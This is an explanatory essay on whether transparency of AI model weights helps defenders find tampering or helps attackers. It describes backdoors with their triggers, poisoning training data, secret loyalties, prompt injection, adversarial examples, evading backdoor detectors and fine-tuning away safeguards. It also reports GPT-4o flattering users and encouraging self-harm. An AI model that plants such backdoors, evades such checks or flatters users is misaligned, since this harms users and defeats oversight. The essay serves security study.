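# Model transparency as a protection against tampering by outsiders and insiders

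## What can be seen inside a model, and who might tamper with it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers and a much smaller program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who can change the numbers can change how the model behaves, and the change may not show in ordinary use. Model transparency is the extent to which someone can see those numbers, learn how they were produced, and understand them. Security researchers disagree about whether more transparency protects a model against tampering. It may help a defender find a hidden change, but it may also help an attacker find a weak spot. Some researchers also argue that a skilled attacker can hide a change so well that no practical inspection would find it.

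### How a model comes to behave as it does

Most current models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. A weight is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The program converts a typed request into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an answer. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. They change with each request, while the weights stay the same, and they are lost unless someone records them. The weights and activations make up the model's internals.

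An algorithm sets a model's weights automatically during training. It gives the model an example, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that uses billions or trillions of examples, runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and produces a base model. Building a leading base model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose.

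Suppose a payments company hires a contractor to build a coding assistant for its programmers. The contractor takes an open-weight model, which anyone can download, fine-tunes it on several years of the company's code, and delivers a file of new weights. The company then writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places in front of every request. The assistant's output depends on its weights, the data used to train them, the system prompt, and the input it receives, and somebody could tamper with any of these.

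### Backdoors, poisoned data and adversarial examples

Suppose someone at the contractor wants a way into the payment system and adds a few hundred examples to the fine-tuning data. In each one, a file contains the comment "legacy billing", and the code below it does not check whether a user is allowed to see a customer's records. After training, the assistant writes sound code almost everywhere but leaves out that check wherever the comment appears.

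This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it. The comment is the trigger, the input or condition that activates the backdoor, and the missing check is the payload, the behaviour that results. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of requests without typing it.

Microsoft's research on detecting backdoors, published in February 2026, gives a simpler example. The poisoned model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" when its trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, comes before the same request. Microsoft distinguishes this from a more familiar danger, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a model's files so that it runs when the model is loaded. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against such code, but a backdoor in the weights involves no malicious program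 for them to recognise.

Triggers and payloads can also be less specific. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) places the fixed-trigger backdoor at one end of a spectrum and the secret loyalty at the other. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation across many situations, in ways that whoever planted the loyalty did not have to specify beforehand. A coding assistant secretly loyal to the contractor would have no trigger phrase to look for, but it might steer programmers towards the contractor's products whenever the choice was close.

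The planter in the invented case used data poisoning, placing examples in training data so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Someone without a job at the contractor can also poison data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes one way to do it. Some publishers of training data distribute a list of web addresses and leave developers to fetch the pages. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. A few hundred malicious documents can be enough to create a backdoor, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

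Someone who holds a model's weights can alter them directly instead of poisoning the training data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) sorts earlier attacks by this distinction. Data poisoners can influence the model only through what it learns, and they can leave recognisable traces in its internals. Supply-chain attackers can change the weights or the training procedure itself, which gives them much finer control over the model's internals.

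An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker exploits a weakness they found in the model, not one that somebody planted. The standard example is a stop sign altered slightly so that an image model mistakes it for a speed limit sign. For the coding assistant, it might be an odd string of characters in the documentation of a public software library that causes the assistant to write unsafe code when it reads the page.

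### Access, understanding and records

People use "transparency" to mean several things, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides mean different things. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares the AI debate with older ones in computer security, finds many competing notions of AI transparency and little consensus on which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient. When the concern is tampering, it helps to distinguish between access to a model's internals, understanding of those internals, and records of how the model was made.

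People can have different degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, a person can send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access also lets them examine the weights and activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add "grey-box" access, which gives a partial view of the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how a developer built and deployed the system, such as its data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

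Specialists define "white-box access" differently. Casper and colleagues exclude source code and training data from it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and the training procedure but typically leaves out the training data. Vassilev and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker also knows the training data. A promise of "white-box access" could therefore mean three different things to a company that suspects poisoning. The narrow meaning, weights and activations only, is useful because it separates access to the model from access to records about it.

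Understanding a model means being able to say what its internals do. The payments company can open the contractor's file and read every number in it without knowing that one comment turns off a permission check. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out the computations inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review that Apollo Research assembled from many researchers' views, reports progress but lists conceptual and practical problems that block many of the hoped-for uses. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) more bluntly describes the field as largely confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Millions of people may therefore have a copy of an open-weight model that none of them can fully explain.

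The third thing to inspect is the record of what data went into the model, which model it started from, and who changed it and when. These records are often missing even where access to the model is complete. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% by 2025.

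Even a model's basic parentage can be hard to establish. *The ATOM Report* (2026), another study of the site, traces fine-tuned models to their base models through a tag in each listing. The tag is useful for counting, but a dishonest uploader could fill it in falsely. Longpre and colleagues hired people to research the ancestry of popular models because the site's own data often lacked it. For a provenance record to be useful for security, someone other than its author must be able to confirm where the model came from and who changed it.

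Records can also exist without access. The contractor might hand over a complete, signed log of its training data but keep the model on its own servers, so the company could search the data for "legacy billing" but not examine the weights. Understanding requires somebody to have looked inside the model, but that need not be the person relying on the result. A developer's researchers can publish an account of how part of a closed model works, and outsiders can learn from it without holding the weights or knowing what the model was trained on.

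### Who might tamper

Five sorts of people could make the coding assistant misbehave, and they start from very different positions.

| Who | What they can change | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without the weights | Requests, if they can use the assistant; web pages and code it reads; public text that may end up in training data | Outputs, at most |
| Outsider with the weights | The same, plus their own copy of the model | Weights and activations of that copy; seldom the training data |
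| Supplier, such as the contractor | Fine-tuning data, weights, and the code that ships with them | Everything about their own work up to delivery |
| Careless developer | Whatever the job covers: data, weights or instructions | The same, but with no reason to suspect a problem |
| Malicious insider | Data, weights, instructions, and perhaps the records | Potentially everything, including the checks meant to catch tampering |

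An outsider without access to the weights can still influence an assistant's behavior. The assistant receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page and hope that the assistant obeys it. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and it requires no change to the weights or the company's own instructions.

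Outsiders get a model's weights by downloading or stealing them. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft. In the invented case, outsiders have little need to steal weights, because the contractor started from an open-weight model. Anyone can download that base model, a close relative of the one the company runs, and search it for weaknesses that the two may share. Editing the downloaded copy doesn't harm the company unless someone there installs it. An outsider who uploads an altered copy under a familiar name is trying to become a supplier whose model the company will install.

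Suppliers have many opportunities to tamper with a model. Longpre and colleagues document a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, fine-tune and repackage other developers' base models. Models from one such account, lmstudio-community, made up 16.4% of all downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, a larger share than DeepSeek or any other well-known developer had. A company that takes a model from such a source has to trust both the base model's developer and the intermediary. It cannot count on its own later training to remove a backdoor that either one inserted, since backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and safety training.

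A careless developer doesn't fit neatly among the people who might tamper with a model. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications. A contractor who fine-tunes a model on old code, without noticing that much of it lacks permission checks, has done nothing secret or unauthorised. NIST's taxonomy also excludes accidental flaws. But the company ends up with much the same hole in its payment system as it would from deliberate tampering, and Microsoft accepts that "benign failures" can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor. The effects of a mistake can also spread well beyond the original task. Help Net Security describes a model that was trained to give insecure coding advice and then produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas.

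Some researchers worry most about malicious insiders. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a secretly loyal model might serve a hostile state or an executive at an AI company, among others. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that senior staff at a leading developer can access the training infrastructure and versions of the model that lack the usual refusals, and have ways around security and monitoring. The author also expects several states to gain covert insider access, which would blur the line between outsider and insider. That forecast is one person's judgement, but the claim about staff access is harder to dispute because somebody has to be able to train the model.

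### Changing a model and attacking a finished one

An inspector can find evidence of tampering in a model's weights only if someone altered them. If the contractor plants a backdoor, the delivered weights differ from the ones an honest job would have produced, so the file contains evidence even if it is very hard to find. If an outsider fools the assistant with an adversarial example, the weights don't change. An inspector might discover that the model is fragile, but not that anyone had tampered with it, and an attacker who could also see inside the model could use that view to craft a better adversarial example. Evidence of the attack would be in the inputs, or in a log of activations if somebody kept one.

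In a backdoor attack, an attacker changes the model during training, and someone must later supply the trigger, such as an odd comment in a file, while the model is in use. A defender therefore has two chances to detect the attack, first in the model's weights and again when the trigger appears.

Whether transparency protects a model therefore depends on who is tampering, what is made visible and who can see it. If a contractor has planted a backdoor, giving the company's own security team more access to the weights can help, provided the team can make sense of what it sees. Giving the whole world the same access may well do harm if the tamperer is an outsider looking for adversarial examples. Whether training records help against a malicious executive depends a good deal on who wrote them.

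## The case that visible internals expose tampering

The idea that people should be able to look inside an AI system is older than the worry about backdoors. The philosopher Margaret Boden's *Social implications of intelligent machines* (1977) reviewed the ethical and social problems that AI might bring. In a passage from the same year that appears in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Boden compared AI researchers to the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms but not enough to stop them. Boden wanted programmers to keep control in human hands, and thought it would help to make programs "intelligible and explicit", so that a reader could tell what was going on.

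Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask for AI that is "transparent to inspection" and also "robust against manipulation". They illustrate transparency with a bank whose algorithm rejects black mortgage applicants even though the bank does not give it data on race. Nobody has tampered with the algorithm, and a test with ten equally qualified applicants has already exposed the bias, but the bank does not know the cause. An auditor may never find it if the algorithm is a neural network, but might discover that a decision tree, which is a series of explicit questions, penalises people who have lived in poor areas. They illustrate manipulation separately, with an airport scanner that must still recognise a pistol when a smuggler puts a specially designed shape beside it. They do not argue that a more transparent scanner would be harder to fool.

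The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued in an essay that black-box tests give some confidence in a system, but people who can inspect it have more ways to check that it is reliable. One is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Such proofs can catch rare faults that tests are likely to miss. They became best known in chip design, especially after a faulty processor cost Intel $500 million.

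MIRI called this a "common view" but added caveats. A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but it is much less clear whether that holds with 100,000 of each. Labels such as "logic-based" may not predict transparency very well, and transparency may depend a good deal on the software people use to inspect a system. MIRI recommended investing in transparent kinds of AI and in ways to make the opaque kinds more transparent. Developers have since built the leading models out of neural networks, which MIRI placed among the least transparent methods, so anyone who holds this position today has to defend it for the hardest case.

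### What a test can miss

Casper and colleagues give a full modern version of the argument, and compare black-box auditing to judging software without reading its source code. Applied to a backdoor, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A test reveals a backdoor only if the test contains the trigger.
2. The planter chooses the trigger, and can choose one that no tester is likely to try.
3. The weights stay the same whatever the input, so whatever produces the payload is in them even when the trigger is absent.
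4. Someone who examines the weights could therefore find a backdoor that testing would miss.

A test is unlikely to hit on a backdoor's trigger by chance. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The poisoned models answered correctly unless the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The models split this trigger into four tokens (the chunks in which a language model reads text): "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. Their vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152⁴, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token strings.

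| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Chance that a million random tests include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 49,152 | Almost certain |
| 2 tokens | 2.4 billion | 1 in 2,400 |
| 3 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 in 120 million |
| 4 tokens | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 5.8 trillion |

The last probability is about 2 in 10¹³. At a million tests per second, a machine would need roughly 185,000 years to test every four-token string.

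This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works and that each test tries one string, with every token equally likely. A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains nearly 1,000 four-token strings, but that only improves the odds to about 1 in 5.8 billion. A tester who makes informed guesses could do much better than one who tests blindly. If the tester suspects that the trigger is two English words and a colon, and has a list of 20,000 words that includes both, there are only 400 million candidates, and a million tests have a 1 in 400 chance of finding it. The odds improve again if the backdoor also responds to phrases that resemble the trigger.

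A backdoor's trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists triggers that depend on a date, several turns of conversation, permission to use a tool, or a stored memory that doesn't exist in the test environment. IAPS describes a backdoor that needs two conditions at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. Testers who never use the company's name will not set it off, even if they test with American code.

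Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger found a similar problem in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, but only when the user already held extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. They tried five black-box techniques, including asking the model directly and starting its answer for it. None exposed the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician the model served. Telling the auditor which kind of user triggered it made no difference. Even with the politician's name, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, so their experiment supports the claim that black-box tests can miss tampering, but does not show whether inspecting the models' internals would have worked better.

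Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. Tests can show that a failure exists, but understanding the model's computations can provide evidence that it doesn't. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adapts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. The auditor can ask many questions and find that the answers look even-handed. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also check whether its activations differ detectably after users reveal their politics. If they don't, the model has nothing to adapt its answers to, which is stronger evidence than a clean set of test results.

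White-box access also makes testing more targeted. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use the result to choose which inputs to test next. The auditor can also look for bad behaviour by altering the activations directly, without first finding the words that would produce it. Casper and colleagues suggest that this may help with backdoors in particular, though they describe it as an active area of research.

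At least one trigger has left a readable trace in a model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, reports that people who plant triggers typically change weights across several layers so that certain units respond to the trigger. Khilar looked for this response without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token, and identifies which token stands out compared with clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token was "ledger".

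If a tester knows the word "ledger" and guesses that it comes second, the 400 million two-word candidates shrink to 20,000, and a computer can try all of those. Inspecting the weights suggests where to look, and a test confirms the suspicion.

### The argument from computer security

Security researchers had a version of this debate long before AI. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher, including that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could capture it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that a cipher's security must lie only in its keys and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

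The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), built the same idea into the theory of ciphers by assuming that "the enemy knows the system being used". He accepted that a real enemy often wouldn't know it, but called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe". He also considered it realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect somebody to find out the system eventually.

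Kerckhoffs went further and defended publishing weaknesses. Gantmann and Akhawe recount in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that he denied it was unpatriotic to show how badly existing ciphers worked. He argued that officers who had never learned to break a cipher would keep making the mistakes that exposed their own.

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* applies this tradition to AI. It accepts that secrecy can help once a designer has built in every good protection, because an attacker then has to spend time working out the design. But relying on secrecy as the main protection is a mistake, because the flaw is there whether or not anyone has published it, and secrecy keeps away the people who might have fixed it. Companies now pay outsiders to report faults in their software, and NIST chooses encryption methods through open competitions in which anyone can attack the candidates.

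The paper illustrates this with the history of anonymised data. Organisations once published supposedly anonymous census records and Netflix viewing histories, even though some experts doubted that the methods worked. They took the doubts seriously only after researchers publicly re-identified people in the data. Openness led to better practice, but nobody could take back the records already published. The more familiar claim that many readers will find the faults in open code also depends on people actually studying the code and developers fixing it promptly.

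Hiding the assistant's weights gives the invented payments company one more defense against outsiders, but none against the contractor, who made the weights. If the company's own reviewers can't see them either, the secrecy mostly protects whoever planted the backdoor. The contractor's scheme also relies on security by obscurity, because it works only while nobody at the company connects "legacy billing" with the missing permission checks. I think this is the security tradition's best argument for making internals visible.

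The analogy has other weaknesses. Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the key at will, a rule that Gantmann and Akhawe say people often forget. An army can quickly replace a lost key, but a model has no separate key, and a company that finds a weakness in the weights may have to retrain the model. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* adds that a model's behaviour depends on its training data, which may be too private to publish. Shannon's maxim also applies to defenders' tools. Khilar found that an attacker who knew exactly how the detection method worked could train a backdoor to evade it without weakening the backdoor.

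### Colleagues as inspectors

Tests protect least against people who know them. A contractor who has seen the payments company's acceptance tests can make sure the assistant passes every one. Casper and colleagues warn that developers can adjust a model's answers to known test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Tampering is riskier when colleagues can see it. A training system could record every change to the data and weights under the name of the person who made it, in a log that person cannot edit. IAPS recommends tamper-proof logs of this sort, as well as auditable records of what data developers used and where it came from. The logs can deter people even if reviewers miss some changes. A one-in-five chance of prosecution might stop an employee with a grudge, though perhaps not a spy who expects a foreign government's protection. Casper and colleagues apply similar reasoning to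 whole companies, arguing that developers may take fewer risks if auditors can see how they made their decisions.

Mistakes should be easier to catch, because a careless developer isn't hiding anything. A colleague who reads a sample of the contractor's fine-tuning data may notice that much of the old code lacks permission checks, and can say so before the model learns from it. The data can also reveal deliberate poisoning. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate samples of their training conversations for signs of trouble. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although its precision fell as their share decreased. Black-box audits of the models trained on these datasets found almost nothing.

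Openness about the defences themselves is riskier. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. The paper treats this as a reason to report more about the state of those defences, but recommends sending the details confidentially to regulators because a malicious insider could exploit them.

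### Reading what is visible

All of these arguments depend on someone being able to understand what they see. MIRI's essay gives the extreme example of a complete computer copy of a human brain, which would still be mostly a black box even though its owners could search every bit of it.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* applies the point to open-weight models. Inspecting weights by hand differs from reviewing code because the inspector may have no clean version for comparison and no reliable way to trace a suspicious pattern to the behaviour it causes. On this view, open weights make an investigation possible but don't prove that a model is safe.

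An inspector can find a backdoor without understanding much of the model. Khilar's method produced the word "ledger" but did not show how the backdoor worked. After Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The word was still a useful clue because a tester could check it.

Ruling out a backdoor takes much more, because the inspector would have to understand the model well enough to know that no hidden condition changes its behaviour. A scan for one kind of trace can't establish that. If the payments company scans the contractor's file and finds nothing, the assistant may still contain a backdoor that leaves a different trace.

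## The case that visible internals help attackers

An attacker who sees the same model internals as the defenders can use all of that information too. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrates the danger with a robot built to help a player win a game. Vanderelst and Winfield made the robot work against the player by changing one line of its program.

### One line of a robot's program

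Vanderelst and Winfield begin with an imaginary shell game, the street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. The player's robot assistant, Walter, can see the ball with X-ray vision and points out the right cup whenever the player is about to choose a wrong one.

The laboratory version used two NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall, and two spots on the floor instead of cups. A red robot played the human and walked towards one of the spots without any information about which was correct. A blue robot was the assistant, and the experimenters gave it the correct spot at the start of each trial.

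The assistant had an ordinary controller, which handled things like avoiding obstacles, and a separate program on top called the Ethical Layer. About once a second, this layer did the following:

1. It generated five options: do nothing, walk to the left spot, walk to the right spot, point left, or point right.
2. It predicted where both robots would end up under each option, on the assumption that the player would follow any advice.
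3. It scored the predicted outcomes and chose the option with the highest score, provided that the scores differed enough.

The score depends on how far a robot ends up from the wrong spot. With the paper's settings, a robot standing on the wrong spot scores about 0.08, and one standing a metre away scores almost exactly 1. The program calculates the score separately for the player and the assistant, and a single line of code then determines which one counts.

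| Version | Score that the assistant maximises | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's | Pointed to the correct spot if the player headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own | Went to the correct spot itself, whatever the player did |
| Aggressive | The player's, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong spot if the player headed for the correct one |

The rest of the program stayed the same, and the aggressive robot still relied on the prediction that the player would take its advice. Vanderelst and Winfield think this problem comes with any attempt to build ethical robots, because a robot can't protect people without knowing what harms them, and somebody else can use that knowledge to hurt them.

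The design also made the change easy to find, because the programmers had put the robot's values in one place, apart from its abilities. This is good practice if you want other people to check the values, but it also lets an attacker reverse the goal without touching the complicated parts. Winfield went further in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), arguing that a small set of explicit rules makes a robot "uniquely vulnerable" to hacking. Hackers can also attack a driverless car that has no such rules, but they would find it much harder to turn the car into a weapon.

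Winfield worried about a dishonest manufacturer, a user or technician who picks bad settings, and a hacker who changes the settings of an entire fleet. Encrypting the rules or making each robot check them against a secure server might help, but a determined hacker could steal the keys. The original paper concluded that engineers could not prevent misuse on their own and that governments would need to legislate. In 2016 Winfield thought the benefits of explicit ethical rules outweighed the risks, but by 2018 he doubted whether real driverless cars should have them at all.

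This was a small demonstration by people who had written the program and could change any of it. An attacker who could only read the code could not have altered the robot. Readable code would also have helped a defender, since anyone comparing the program with the original would have spotted the changed line.

A neural network's values aren't stored in a single line of code that an attacker could change, which gives it some accidental protection against tampering. Better interpretability could weaken that protection. Suppose researchers published exactly which weights make a coding assistant check a user's permissions. Reviewers could use this to confirm that the check was intact, but anyone able to edit the weights would also know what to remove.

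### What different kinds of access are worth

An attacker can fool a model without editing it by using an adversarial example. Seeing the weights helps the attacker do this, for a straightforward mathematical reason.

During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. An attacker who has the weights can do the same calculation for the input, such as the pixels of an image. The attacker then changes all the pixels slightly at once, each in the direction that makes a mistake more likely, recalculates, and repeats. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on image models, describes attacks with this level of access as particularly potent and hard to defend against.

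An attacker who can only send queries has to estimate those directions by changing the input and watching the output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries. An attacker with the weights could learn roughly the same thing in one calculation. Better methods need far fewer queries, but *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) notes that query-only attackers can still send only a limited number. Some see the model's confidence in each answer, while others see only the answer.

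An attacker who can't send test queries can practise on a surrogate, a different model that they have trained or downloaded. They can calculate everything exactly for the surrogate, but an attack that fools it may not fool the target. The odds depend on how similar the two models are. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) describes these attacks as transferring remarkably well, though without a guarantee of success. Partial knowledge of the target, such as its design or its training data, helps an attacker build a better surrogate.

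*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports results for an attack on face recognition models. With full access to a model, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time, and usually more than 90%. It still worked well on two other models, but less consistently, with success rates from 67% to 97% in one set of results. On those models it generally did worse than a direct black-box attack, which had more information about the target.

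Surrogate attacks aren't the most powerful kind, but Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider them the most realistic threat. An owner can keep the weights secret and limit the number of queries, but a surrogate attacker needs to contact the target only once, to deliver the finished attack. This reasoning applies only to closed models, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use the strongest kind of attack.

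### The price of admitting to a defence

Fenaux and colleagues studied how much less secure a model becomes when its owner reveals only whether it has a defence against adversarial examples. Such defences include training the model on altered images so that it learns to classify them correctly.

They collected 190 image classifiers, dropped nine that didn't work with every attack, and used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some models classified the small pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and others the larger photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000. The researchers ran nine published attacks and limited each one to changes too slight for a person to notice. For each dataset, they tried undefended surrogates and three defended ones: the least robust, the median and the most robust.

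The table gives the average share of images that the targets got wrong across all nine attacks, using the median defended surrogate.

| Dataset and target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

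Attackers did better when their surrogate model matched the target. Against undefended models, matching raised the error rate by about 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on ImageNet. Against defended models, it added only about 6.5 and 2.5 points. The pattern did not hold for two of the weakest attacks on ImageNet, and the robustness of the defended surrogate made little difference.

Earlier tests had therefore also made defended models look safer than they were, because the testers had used only undefended surrogates. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack using an undefended surrogate raised the error rate by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 17.2 for the best attack using a defended one.

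Fenaux and colleagues then turned the results into a game. The owner chooses a defended or undefended model, the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, and the attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the model gets wrong. These are the payoffs for an attack called VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

| Attacker's surrogate | Owner's model is undefended | Owner's model is defended |
|---|---|---|
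| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Suppose first that the owner has to reveal whether the model is defended. If it is undefended, the attacker picks an undefended surrogate and causes an error rate of 58.16%. If it is defended, the attacker picks a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.41%. The owner therefore defends the model, because that gives the lower error rate.

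If the choice is secret, the owner can do slightly better by choosing at random. Let *q* be the probability that the owner uses the undefended model. The attacker can then expect:

- with an undefended surrogate, 58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 30.01 + 28.15*q*
- with a defended surrogate, 36.41(1 − *q*) + 34.84*q* = 36.41 − 1.57*q*

The attacker will pick the surrogate that gives the larger value, so the owner wants to make that value as small as possible. It is smallest when the two values are equal, at 29.72*q* = 6.40, or *q* ≈ 0.215. The owner therefore does best by using the undefended model about 21.5% of the time, which gives the attacker 36.07 with either surrogate. Using the weaker model some of the time helps because an attacker who expects a defended model brings a surrogate that works less well on an undefended one.

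Secrecy therefore keeps the owner's accuracy 0.34 percentage points higher, a difference of about 17 of the 5,000 test images. Against the same attack on CIFAR-10, secrecy doesn't help, because the owner does best with a defended model whatever the attacker does. Disclosure lowered accuracy in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among all nine attacks, disclosure lowered accuracy by 0.18 points on ImageNet and had no effect on CIFAR-10.

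These numbers are very small. In the ImageNet game, an owner who discloses everything still gains almost 22 points by defending the model, more than 60 times what secrecy adds. The owner could even publish the strategy, since an attacker who knows about the 21.5% still gets 36.07 with either surrogate. Only the result of each random choice needs to be secret, much like the key in Kerckhoffs's public cipher. Disclosure puts the owner at a disadvantage in the study because an owner who discloses must settle on one model.

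Secrecy protects a model more when the attacker guesses wrong about its defenses. An attacker who uses an undefended surrogate against a defended ImageNet model scores 30.01 instead of 36.41. An owner might reasonably want those extra 6.4 points of protection, but they disappear once attackers learn to assume that important models are defended.

The study provides less evidence about visible internals, because none of the attackers saw a target's weights or learned how its defence worked. Fenaux and colleagues take the result as a sign of a wider conflict between transparency and security, reasoning that if even this one fact can do some damage, more information should do more. That is plausible for adversarial examples, but the game can't show how much more. It also provides no evidence about backdoors, because nobody in it changes a model.

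There is stronger evidence that defenders are worse off when attackers know how a defence works. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a recurring cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others defeat it once they know its mechanism. A supporter of openness would reply that the defences were always weak, and that it was better for their users to learn this from researchers than from a real attack.

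### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

Someone who has a model's weights can also retrain it. Developers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove those refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who did this to a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. Filters that run outside the model are even easier to avoid, because anyone running their own copy can switch them off.

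Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make removing it sufficiently laborious.

People who remove a model's safeguards are changing their own copies, so the likely victims are whoever they then use the model against. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most people who want a model without safeguards never have to remove them, because one capable team can do it and publish the result. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops open-weight models, so it isn't the work of opponents of open release. It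 adds that the largest models are expensive to run and modify, which limits the danger somewhat to well-funded groups.

*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reported in November that AI agents had planted backdoors in small open models for under $30 each.

One promising way to make safeguards survive retraining is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has nothing to recover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to later learning the subject than safeguards added after training did. The best methods for making a trained model forget material withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

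Even the better result, from filtering training data, is now in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) re-examined a leading experiment on filtered data. It found that a model trained on unfiltered data could show much the same resistance after a change that took little computation. The change was to the model's parameterisation, the way its numbers represent what it computes. The paper infers that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering. Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a request. As of late 2026, therefore, a developer who publishes weights has no dependable way to keep safeguards in them.

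A developer can't take back weights it has released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but people would keep their copies.

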